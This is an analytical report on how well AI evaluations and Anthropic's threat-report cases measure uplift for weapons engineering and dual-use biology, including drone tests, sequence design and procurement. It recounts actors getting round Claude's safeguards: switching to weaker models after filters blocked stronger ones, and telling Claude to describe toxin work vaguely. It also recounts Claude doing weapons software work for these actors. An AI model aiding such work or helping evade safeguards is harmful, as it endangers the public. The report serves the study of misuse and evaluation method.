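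Opus 5's overall success rate of 20% depends heavily on which settings Anthropic chose. The model succeeded on 48 of 60 launches in the easiest setting but on only about 60 of 480 (12.5%) in the other eight. If Anthropic had added three more settings that no model could solve, the overall rate would have dropped to 15%. The results for each setting are therefore more useful than the average.

The gap between Kimi K3 and the best models also varies by test, so a single figure for how far open-weight models lag behind would not capture these differences. In the easiest setting of the vehicle test, Opus 5 succeeded about five times as often as Kimi K3. When the second test used a moving target, the gap was much smaller, with 76% for Opus 5 and 53% for Kimi K3. The third test had the drone fly a route with unreliable satellite positioning. Kimi K3 flew well when the signal was good, but ended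 well over 100 meters from its destination whenever the signal was missing or false. Opus 5 got within five meters on about a third of its flights when the signal dropped out. No model succeeded in the hardest setting.

Small differences between models may be due to luck. The launches within a trial are not independent, because the model keeps revising the same software. If the software never works in one of the five trials, that can lower the model's rate for that setting by as much as 20 percentage points. The difference between 80% and 70% is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5 is better than Mythos Preview, but the difference between 80% and 15% is much harder to explain by chance.

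The vehicle test also counts the early launches, when a model is still finding its mistakes. A model that missed six times and then succeeded six times would score 50%, the same as one that succeeded on every other launch, though the first probably ended up with better software. A weapons program would use only the finished version, so this score can understate how useful the model is. The navigation test avoids this by giving each model 12 flights to develop its software and then scoring the software on five new flights.

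### Whether the drone scores are a floor

Anthropic describes the drone results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet access, no library of complete solutions and no person examining the flight data in detail. A motivated person would have all of these, and Anthropic thinks a human partner with web research and real-world tests could fix most of the mistakes that held back the weaker models. Parts of the simulation were also harder than reality. For example, real drones can carry better cameras, and some come with components that do part of the work the models had to do.

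Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly, and it reports no scores for human engineers. A minimum for the model's score does not establish a minimum for its uplift, because uplift also depends on how well a team would do without the model. For example, the model's help might raise one team's launch success rate from 75% with existing software to 85%, and another team's from 5% to 85%. The gains are 10 and 80 percentage points, but the model's score of 80% on its own is compatible with both. A state program that already has good software might not improve its success rate at all, though the model could still save its engineers time.

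A model's result alone is not certain to be a floor even for what a person and a model could achieve together, because many of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did worse with AI than the AI did alone. The simulated images were also much simpler than what a real camera would record, so software that works in the simulator might fail outdoors. Anthropic accepts that nothing can replace testing on hardware, and it expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint.

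The tests are better at tracking progress than at measuring uplift. They separate strong models from weak ones, and the hardest settings leave room for higher scores. Real actors have also tried to use AI for the task being tested, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of them. But the scores will soon be out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published two months after the tests, reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations.

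### From a simulator to a real drone

One project did include a flight with real hardware. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real-world settings, tested whether models could program a drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into five steps (mapping the office, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognizing the person and following them) and built a simulated test of each. It calls the set Drone-Bench.

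The baseline was software that Andon Labs' staff, who are not full-time roboticists, had written with the help of AI coding agents. Anthropic and Andon Labs argue that people working without AI are no longer a realistic comparison for software engineering. This is reasonable, since a baseline includes older models. But such a baseline goes out of date as coding agents improve, so a model that passes one year may offer little advantage over the tools available the next.

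Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers. The best, Fable 5, matched or beat the baseline on every step except mapping, where the leading score was about 47% of the baseline. When the testers ran the whole job on a real drone, Fable 5's software was better than the baseline at recognizing and following the person. But errors in the map carried over into the next two steps, and the drone flew into a wall that the software had treated as a doorway.

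The simulated scores predicted this outcome fairly well, because the step that failed in the simulator also caused the failure in the office. This gives some support for relying on simulated tests, although the evidence comes from one office, slow flights and a small number of people. A test that counted only complete runs would have given Fable 5 a zero. Anthropic and Andon Labs point out that later success would then look like a sudden jump, while the scores for separate steps show gradual progress with only one step still missing.

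They also argue that a model able to complete all five steps could do the whole job at least as well as Andon Labs did, but this assumes the models are more reliable than they are. The success on four steps refers to the best of ten simulated runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three steps. A model that reaches the baseline on 20% of its attempts at a step has about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. It would still rarely complete the whole job, because all five steps have to succeed in the same attempt.

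The best run matters more than the average when failed attempts do little damage. An engineer who can check ten versions in a simulator overnight can keep the best one. If every failed attempt destroys a drone, the average is a better guide.

### Eleven minutes for 2.5 hours of reading

Anthropic's September tests also covered intelligence analysis, which, like weapons development, involves finding the important details in a large body of records. The company generated artificial social media posts for two fictional protest movements and built 200 tasks from them. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people by relevance to an investigation.

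The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model proposes eight links between accounts and six are right, its precision is 0.75. If there are ten real links, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people. Kimi K3 was about as good as the leading models at the easy and medium linking tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. Anthropic regards the scores as a rough comparison between models, not a measure of how well the models would do in a real investigation, because the posts contained repetitive and unnatural phrasing.

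The median task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person about 2.5 hours to read and much longer to analyze. Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment of a task this long in about 11 minutes on average, which is nearly 14 times as fast as a person could read the task.

These times do not yet measure the labor saved. The 2.5 hours is an estimate of reading time, and nobody timed an analyst on the whole task. A skilled analyst might search for key details and skip most of the text, or might spend days on the task. The 11 minutes is the model's running time and excludes the time a person would spend instructing it and checking its answers. The saving also depends on the model's score, because an analyst who acts on a false link could waste far more time than the model saved.

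The net saving depends heavily on how long it takes to check the AI's answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analysis takes 8 hours without AI. With AI, the analyst spends 15 minutes preparing the request and 2.5 hours checking the answer by reading everything, and there is a 30% chance of an error that takes 3 hours to fix. The formula gives a net saving of 8 − (0.25 + 2.5 + 0.3 × 3), or 4.35 hours. If the analyst could check the answer in half an hour, the saving would be 6.35 hours. If checking meant repeating the whole analysis, the work would take longer with AI than without it.

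The larger benefit may come from records that nobody would otherwise have read. One person would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work, to read a thousand collections of this size, while a model could process many of them in parallel. Anthropic suggests that the effort this kind of analysis requires, rather than secrecy, has often protected people from it. A program with large archives could therefore benefit even if its analysts worked as many hours as before, but a measure of labor saved would not include that benefit.

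### One chemical analysis, timed in several ways

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a harmless example of how much the choice of comparison matters. Opus 5 analyzed a laboratory's raw data from two standard tests of a compound's structure and purity. It worked on both in parallel, taking 23 minutes for one and 19 for the other. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

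| Comparison | Time without the model | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's hands-on processing for the structure test | About 2 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Chemist's usual analysis of a sample | 30–60 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Laboratory's finished report | 4 days | About 25 minutes |

Depending on the row, the model took more than ten times as long as the laboratory, was up to about twice as fast, or was about 230 times as fast, because the rows measure different things. The two minutes cover only the processing of one spectrum, while the four days include time the sample spent waiting while staff did other work. A laboratory could avoid most of that wait by giving the sample priority, with or without AI.

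The most relevant measure of labor saved is the chemist's half hour to an hour, minus the time needed to instruct the model and check its work. Some checking would be necessary, since in a follow-up analysis the model first overstated a result, although it then found and corrected the mistake itself.

### Borrowed baselines

Evaluators who lack a human baseline sometimes use one from a similar task. Anthropic asked models to estimate where 6,000 social media photographs had been taken, then compared their errors with those of competitive players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, compared with 151 km for the top 0.01% of players. But the players saw different images and could look around within each scene. The model is plausibly better than expert players, but the comparison doesn't establish by how much.

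The choice of score also affects these results. Opus 5's median error was about half of Kimi K3's (181 km compared with 385 km), but the two models placed almost the same share of photographs within 1 km (18% and 16.7%). For a user who can act only on a precise location, Kimi K3, the open-weight model, is nearly as good.

In a related test of locating people from their written posts, Anthropic compared the models with a rule that always guesses New York City. The rule's median error was 727 km, while the models' were between about 20 and 31 km. This shows that the models got location information from the posts, but not that they did better than an analyst would have. Because the data had been public since 2010, Anthropic also checked whether the models had memorized it by giving them only the users' pseudonyms. None did better than the New York rule.

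### Designing biological sequences for CB-2

Two automated tests developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics contribute to the CB-2 verdicts. In one, a model receives RNA sequences, each with a value from an unidentified laboratory measurement. It has to predict the values for other sequences and design new sequences with the highest values it can. The data are unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

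This test has a much better human comparison than the drone tests. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours to do it. Each model made eight attempts and had computing tools for two hours per attempt. Anthropic set two thresholds for a model's average score: the 75th percentile of the human scores and the highest human score.

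In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had passed the first mark but not the second on both prediction and design. Its predictions also beat the 90th percentile of the human scores. Mythos 5 passed the first mark in June, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any participant did, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 also passed the first mark in September, and one of its attempts beat the best participant at prediction. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches the top performers in this job market on tasks of this length.

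Scoring the best of eight attempts is generous, because a user would not know which attempt was best without testing the designs. The averages are a fairer comparison and are still impressive, but the human scores go back to 2018, and some of the earlier participants might do better with today's software.

The test still does not measure uplift, because no group of people worked with the model. Anthropic inferred that Mythos Preview could notably help teams design better sequences from a small amount of data, but said the implications for longer tasks were unclear. The results suggest that a team without such a specialist would gain a lot on this step, but they are much weaker evidence of how much a specialist would gain.

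In another version of the test, the models received eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, 24 hours of access to computing tools and twice the text allowance. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 improved on most measures and Mythos 5.1 on all of them. This supports the outside reviewers' suspicion that the two-hour version understates the models' ability. But the longer version added both resources and information, so it is unclear which helped. There are also no human results for this version.

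The other test concerns the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Models had to predict which of 1,000 modified shells would assemble correctly. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing would score 0.5. There is no human baseline. Anthropic compared the models with a simple use of an existing specialized program, and every model from Sonnet 4.6 onward scored higher.

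In one version of the task, the models received public data on a related but different shell, which could mislead them. Several earlier models did worse with these data than without them, while Mythos 5 did about equally well either way. Giving models such data is close to planting mistakes in their input to see whether they notice them.

Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of a model's ability to design or assess new biological sequences. If that is right, a low score is reassuring because the model lacks a skill it would need, but a high score does not show that the model has the other necessary skills. Models had already passed the first mark on the RNA test by April, so later passes have added little to the case for or against a CB-2 verdict.

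In *Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside reviewers criticized Anthropic for introducing no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026, the date they give for the RNA test. The RNA test is older than that, since it appears in April's results for Mythos Preview. The reviewers recommend new tests aimed at the bottlenecks to causing catastrophic harm, or at safe substitutes for them.

Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests may miss risks from general improvements that make biological research more productive. This is a serious gap for measuring component-level assistance, because much of its value may come from saving a little time on many tasks. The tests may also miss how difficult models are to use well in real research. In the longer exercise with Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, evaluators found the model very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor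 at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A test that supplies a clear goal and a fixed set of data requires little of that judgment.

### Designs that a laboratory checked

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to design small proteins that would attach to particular target proteins, an early step in developing some medicines. The models used existing specialized programs and had almost no human help. Outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 worked, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one working design.

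The success rate was between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and on whether it worked on all the targets at once or one at a time. Anthropic gives 10–15% as typical, based on results in a public database. This baseline is useful, but the projects in the database had different targets and resources. A controlled comparison would give experts the same targets, computing power and time, with and without the model.

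A higher success rate can also reduce laboratory work much more than it raises the chance of finding a design that works. With 30 designs for a target and a 12.5% chance that each one works, a team has about a 98% chance of at least one success if the designs are independent. Doubling the rate to 25% raises this to almost 100%, but it cuts the average number of designs the team has to test to find one that works from eight to four. In practice, the designs for a target are not independent. For one difficult target, the laboratories could not confirm that any of the 90 designs worked.

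The model also saved time on design, which usually takes experts days or weeks. The sessions lasted one or two days, but people had to write instructions of roughly 30,000 tokens, perhaps 20,000 words, although they could reuse them for many targets. Laboratory testing still takes weeks. If design takes three weeks and testing takes four, cutting design to two days shortens the project from 49 days to 30. A program with plenty of laboratory space would benefit mainly from the faster design, while one that can test only a few proteins at a time might benefit more from the higher success rate.

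## Observed AI use in weapons engineering and state-linked biology

Real use shows which tasks people in weapons programs choose to give to AI, whereas in a laboratory test the evaluator chooses the task. The main public record of these choices is Anthropic's threat report of September 10, 2026, which describes six cases involving conventional weapons and five involving biological research that could also have military uses. In every case, AI helped with some steps while people did the rest. Anthropic did not measure how any of these projects would have gone without its models, so the cases are much better evidence of which steps people want help with than of how much difference the help made.

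### How Anthropic found and chose the cases

Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually pieced together secret weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can see some of this work as it happens. Anthropic found the weapons engineering cases through internal investigations. One of the biology investigations began when a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests, blocked a user.

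The cases come from operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse, so they can't show how common such use is or how much AI helps an average program.

Anthropic came closest to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the results could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company did not say how many had this potential. Since most did not, the number could be as high as 17.

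Anthropic could see conversations and code, but not workshops or laboratories. Some of the activity left no stored text for it to read, and some users worked with other companies' models or with software on their own computers. Work split into pieces is harder to recognize because each piece can look ordinary. The best-hidden programs are therefore probably the least likely to appear in the record. Anthropic treats an openly stated harmful aim as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated.

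The cases also say little about the strongest models of 2026. None of the weapons or biology cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

Readers have to rely on Anthropic's own account of these cases. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, notes that the company was planning to go public and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over AI safety two days earlier. A company in that position has reasons to appear vigilant and to present its models as capable, but also reasons to play down any help they gave to a weapons program. It is hard to say which way these motives would bias the reported cases. Two outside experts reviewed the threat report before its release, but that does not mean they examined the records behind it.

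### Progress and uplift

In its chapter on cyberattacks, Anthropic uses something close to the usual definition of uplift: how much more harm actors caused with AI than without it, considering speed, scale and depth. But for two of the weapons cases, its diagrams under the heading of uplift show which stages of an engineering project the actors worked on. One diagram also uses Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-level scale that runs from a basic idea to a system proven in operation.

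These levels would make reasonable milestones for an evaluation, but they don't measure how much AI helped. A team that reaches level 5 in six months with AI might have needed seven months without it, or might never have got there.

The table below covers the three main engineering cases and four of the five biology cases.

| Case | What the people already had | What AI helped with | Known result |
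|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket cell in Yemen | Hardware, experience with it, open-source software | Writing and reviewing software, simulation, studying a failed test | One test, which appears to have failed |
| Drone project in Russia | Hardware, programming work, ties to a university | Writing and testing software | Tests in simulation, code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Planning software in China | Links to military research institutes, another AI model | Software design, modeling, user interface | 12 versions of a suite of about 16 modules |
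| Avian influenza | A research group that probably had virus samples | Data analysis, study design, editing | A plan in its very early phases |
| Chikungunya | Researchers and a military institute | Editing, after Anthropic's filters had blocked earlier requests | The research continued |
| Toxins (two cases) | State-supported research programs | Computational design, progress reports | Research outputs of unknown value |

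### The rocket cell in Yemen

The case that had advanced furthest in physical testing involved a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. Anthropic does not name the group. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz writes that the context points to the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia.

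The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "in place of human software engineers". It ran several copies at once, with one writing flight software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It also used Claude for a flight simulation. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests.

Anthropic says that the actors in its weapons development cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, and the Yemeni group built on open-source software. AI replaced the labor of programmers, and its value depends on which programmers the group could otherwise have used. If the group had its own programmers, AI freed them for other work. If it could have hired some, AI saved money and perhaps a few months. If it had neither option, the software might not have existed without AI. The group's conversations with Claude are consistent with all three possibilities.

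The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

This would score zero on an end-to-end test, but one failure is weak evidence that the AI help was worthless. The fault may have been in the software or in a part that AI did not help with. Early tests often fail even in well-supplied programs, as Livermore's first two did.

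Speed matters more when a team can try again. Suppose a team takes six weeks to revise its software after a failed test and two weeks to prepare the next one, so it can run five tests in 40 weeks. If AI halves the software work, the team can run eight. With an independent 20% chance of success on each test, its chance of at least one success rises from 67% to 83%. But if the team also has to build a new vehicle for each test, and this takes eight weeks alongside the other work, it can still run only five tests even with the faster software work. Anthropic had limited visibility into the wider program, so nobody outside the group can say which case is closer to the truth.

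The group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software, and it kept the toolkit after Anthropic banned its accounts. If Claude helped to build the toolkit, some of the uplift will outlast the group's access to Claude, and a measure that counted only hours saved during the conversations would not include it.

### Whether students could have done it

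Some outside commentary treats the Yemeni case as evidence that AI can substitute for expertise. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, makes this claim in the title of its article *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026). In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier expects more cases of this kind because AI spreads expertise and capability to more people.

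Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, replied that the work was nothing special and that nobody needs AI to do it. He compared it to a group project for second-year undergraduates, and pointed out that university rocket clubs build similar control systems and that plenty of open-source code is available.

This objection about the baseline is valid but incomplete. If a few students could have written the software, AI did not make an impossible task possible, but it could still have saved time. If four students would take three months and one person with AI takes two weeks, AI has saved more than 11 person-months. That might matter a great deal to a small armed group with few programmers, and hardly at all to a group that could easily recruit them.

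Robinson's comparison is also much stronger for the basic software than for the whole program. He was responding to a description of work on software for one small flight computer, and a student rocket that flies on a calm day does not have to meet a weapon's demands. The failed test may mean that the remaining work was beyond both students and AI, or just that the group needed another attempt.

Anthropic says the group already had experience, so "bypassing" expertise seems too strong. It might be more accurate to say that people who knew their hardware used AI to fill a gap in software engineering. Such component-level assistance would be much less useful to a novice without hardware or experience.

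### The Russian drone project and the Chinese planning software

The people behind the Russian case were probably freelancers, and Anthropic does not think they were a state body. They were building software for armed drones that would coordinate with one another and could select and attack targets, including people, without human approval. They said the defense ministry and other Russian state bodies funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this.

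The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. It was therefore already earning money from other projects and probably had competent programmers, for whom AI would mainly save time.

The dates of this case put a rough upper limit on how long the work took. The operation began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had disrupted it by the end of August. In at most three and a half months, the team wrote and tested several parts of the system in simulation, trained software to recognize targets, and loaded code onto real circuit boards. That seems fast for a small team, but Anthropic does not report how long similar freelancers would take without AI, or how well the parts worked together.

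The drone software tests that Anthropic published on the same day as the threat report don't provide the missing baseline either, because no human engineers took them.

In the Chinese case, a defense researcher used Claude to build software for planning electronic warfare and attacks on air defenses. The software analyzed an opponent's systems, ranked them as targets and assigned resources over several days. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences.

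Twelve versions of about 16 modules is a lot of output, but the quantity doesn't show whether it is good. A planning tool can quickly produce wrong answers, and checking them would require data on how the real systems perform. Anthropic similarly warns that its count of the weapons systems mentioned most often in the conversations reflects the researcher's interests, not what the software could do.

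The researcher also ran another AI model on an internal network and connected the planning software to it. The baseline for measuring Claude's uplift is therefore a team that already had that model. If the other model could have done most of the programming more slowly, Claude's uplift was only the difference between the two, though AI as a whole may have provided a large uplift. The researcher presumably still had the other model after Anthropic banned the accounts.

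The remaining three conventional weapons cases mainly involved a defense proposal, purchasing and the collection of public information.

### The avian influenza researcher

In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a region where it does not offer its models had been using Claude to study how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. Such work can help scientists recognize a dangerous natural strain early, but the researcher's plan could also have produced a virus more capable of causing a pandemic.

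The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Claude helped with the scientific literature, study design, data analysis, prioritizing experiments, and editing. Anthropic examined the exchanges in detail and judged that the uplift was "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design".

The wording is a little odd, because coming up with a study and designing it are not usually clerical work. Anthropic probably means that Claude did routine parts of these steps while the researcher supplied the scientific judgment. If so, the case shows why evaluators should not infer the value of AI help from the name of the step, because "study design" could mean proposing the central experiment or putting a list of samples into a table.

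Anthropic's judgment is plausible because the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which cannot do biology research at an expert's level. The researcher used these models because Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of research on the more capable ones. Anthropic estimates that a more capable model would have provided substantially more uplift.

A weak model can still save an expert's time. Sonnet 4's limits are a strong reason to doubt that it replaced the researcher's expertise, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it saved labor. The number of messages doesn't show whether it saved time, because reading and correcting answers also takes time. Over 3,000 messages, an average net gain or loss of one minute per message would add up to 50 hours gained or lost. People don't usually keep using a tool for weeks unless they think it helps, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought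 AI was helping them when they were working more slowly with it.

Even 50 hours might not have produced the results any sooner. The research group probably had physical access to the viruses, and the plan depended on laboratory work and animal experiments, which Claude could not speed up directly.

### Chikungunya and toxins

The chikungunya case began with a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and better evade the immune system. The application suggested that civilian scientists would do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked all the exchanges related to the request, so Claude provided no uplift at this point.

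The research went ahead anyway, and Anthropic later saw Claude editing documents about its results. This case comes closest to a comparison with and without Claude, and it suggests that the project did not depend on Claude's help with the funding application. It does not show how the project would have gone without AI, because the researchers could turn to other models.

In the two toxin cases, Claude helped with more technical work. One researcher built a catalog of animal venom components and software to design improved versions of them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned a range of toxins for a national research program and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's filters mostly let this work through because they are meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

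Both researchers already had a specialty and state support, and Anthropic does not estimate how much time Claude saved them. It says only that, across the dual-use work it has seen, Claude's help ranged from organizing documents to "true research assistance and acceleration". It does not say what slower pace this acceleration is measured against. In the remaining biology case, a user had Claude draft a grant application.

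### What the company could still measure

A company can see an actor's work only while the actor is using its model. After it bans the account, it can't see how the work proceeds without the model, which makes a before-and-after comparison almost impossible. The chikungunya case was an exception only because the people involved regained access within days.

Anthropic could still estimate some of the missing baseline from the work it recovered. Epoch AI's method of estimating hours from finished code would work on the Yemeni or Russian software. Anthropic could also give harmless versions of the same tasks to engineers of similar skill and have half of them work without AI. Either approach would estimate the labor saved on the software, but not the calendar time saved.

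### How outside experts read the biology cases

Anthropic describes the people in the biology cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm, so it withheld their names, institutions and countries. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but found it concerning that a military institution was involved.

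The two experts who reviewed the threat report before its release were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that the cases were chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

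Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, disagrees. He told Gounder that it was impossible to tell how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons program. The pathogens are current public health threats, and the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge a project, he would want to know about the scientists' publications, the institution, its funding, and any other evidence that the country has a weapons program. Secrecy can be a warning sign, but these scientists may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity likewise told Gounder that the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get.

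Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber may be right about some of these scientists, but he assumes a purpose that Anthropic says it could not establish. The company does not take the cases as evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent.

A model that saves a vaccine researcher 50 hours of data analysis could save a weapons researcher about as much on the same analysis. The cases would therefore be useful evidence of AI uplift for skilled biologists even if every project was peaceful, provided someone measured the hours saved.

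The cases also differ from what many experts worry about most. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had training and institutional support, and at least some had laboratories. Anthropic may be worse at detecting novices or better at blocking them, so the cases don't refute the experts, but they are a reason to measure how much AI helps people who are already skilled.

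More evidence of this kind depends on companies' willingness to publish it. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for publishing the evidence but stressed that its efforts were voluntary. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are having to decide for all of society what counts as unsafe, without democratic oversight.

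## Procurement and documentation

Three of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report mainly involved office work: buying goods, writing a defense proposal and writing a grant application. This work matters to a weapons program because engineers cannot test a part until someone buys it, and a project may have to wait until someone approves its proposal or budget. It matters even more under export controls, laws that require sellers to get a government license before shipping certain goods abroad. If one supplier turns a buyer down, the buyer has to write to others, compare new offers and prepare new documents.

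Scientific tests tend to leave out procurement and documentation. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, and Anthropic ran its drone tests in a simulator, so no one had to order parts. Delivery delays would make a trial of laboratory skill hard to interpret, and researchers who tried to order restricted goods could break the law. Evaluators also usually want to find out whether a model knows biology or engineering, and skill at purchasing is little evidence of that. Anthropic's trial with five teams did cover acquisition, but only in written plans.

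### What export controls have cost sanctioned programs

Iraq's weapons programs needed a great deal of administration. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC, reports that over 200 foreign suppliers provided critical technology, equipment and materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs from the mid-1970s to 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks and dozens of shipping companies also took part. The paperwork included tenders, offers, contracts, insurance and customs documents, bank transfers and certificates of delivery.

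Several governments began requiring export licenses in the mid-1980s. By the end of the decade, Iraq's chemical program was short of materials and equipment, its biological program had failed to buy large equipment for a production plant, and some of its missile projects had slowed. Iraq still obtained some restricted goods, but through more complicated and expensive transactions. UNMOVIC concluded that licensing had significantly slowed and limited Iraq's purchasing before 1991 without stopping it.

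Experts who monitored sanctions on Iran came to a similar view. According to the UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report* (2011), sanctions were slowing Iran's prohibited nuclear and missile programs by restricting purchases for them. In its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012), the panel made the narrower claim that sanctions were slowing the purchase of some critical items for the nuclear program while uranium enrichment continued. The panel found the effect of UN sanctions hard to assess, partly because individual countries had imposed stronger ones.

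Delays of the same length can involve very different amounts of office work. A clerk might spend a year writing to suppliers, or write one letter and wait a year for the answer. AI could save a lot of labor in the first case and almost none in the second.

Prices are easier to measure. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of restricted goods critical to Russia's war effort. The value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period after the controls began in 2022. In 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300%, or four times what China's other customers paid. But Russia's average premium over the world price, across all its suppliers, was under 50% for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such estimates depend heavily on the method.

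Other studies also found higher prices. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) describes a Bank of Finland study that found prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold to other countries. Russia's prices rose by about 72% relative to those paid by other buyers (1.87/1.09). Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that the prices of sanctioned goods rose even when the goods came from countries that had not imposed sanctions.

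The higher prices a program pays can help evaluators decide what to measure, even though they are not a labor cost. Suppose a program buys goods that would normally cost $10 million, pays 50% extra and employs ten purchasing clerks at $50,000 a year each. The premium costs $5 million and the clerks cost $500,000. AI that halves the clerks' work saves $250,000, while AI that finds offers 5% cheaper saves $750,000, which an evaluator who counted only hours would miss.

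### A buyer, a proposal and a grant application

The Russia-based buyer claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Anthropic believes the customers were probably in the Russian government and defense industry, but could not confirm this for every order. The buyer used Claude to write tender specifications, requests for quotes in three languages, letters about deliveries, and briefings for a director. AI agents also collected prices for about 40 items per tender and merged the results from several spreadsheets.

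Anthropic says this completely automated a workflow that would otherwise have required extensive manual work by a clerk, but it does not report how long the clerk would have taken, how often the prices were wrong or how much time the buyer spent checking them. If the buyer did not check the results, the automation could have saved a lot of time but produced unreliable tenders.

In the second case, a China-based user wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapons system and a presentation for executives. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese defense manufacturer. The user had Claude criticize each draft as a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. Claude also helped with a specification meant to win a manufacturer's approval and with some of the system's software.

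Anthropic says the user shortened the time needed for certification and compliance documents and sped up the usual cycle of human review. Criticism from a model may catch mistakes before a human reviewer sees them, but the people who decide whether to fund or certify the system must still approve it. Anthropic does not report whether they accepted the proposal. If they rejected it, the user may have saved months of writing without getting the system funded or certified.

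The third case was a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. The research aimed to learn how these viruses disable the immune system, knowledge that could be used to weaken a virus or make one more dangerous. A user produced the application with Opus 5 in about an hour, and Anthropic's filters did not block it.

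An hour is very little time for a grant application, and Claude did more than clerical work, drafting the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Claude mainly saved typing if the user already had these ideas, but otherwise it may have done work that usually requires a trained scientist, though perhaps not well. The hour excludes any checking the laboratory did afterward, and it is unclear whether anyone funded the research.

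### How long defense paperwork takes without AI

A lawful weapons program can provide the kind of baseline these cases lack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 24 major defense programs that had recently needed permission to enter a new phase. According to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015), the programs spent an average of 5,600 staff days each documenting the required information. At 230 working days a year, that is about 24 years of work for one person. The whole process took over two years.

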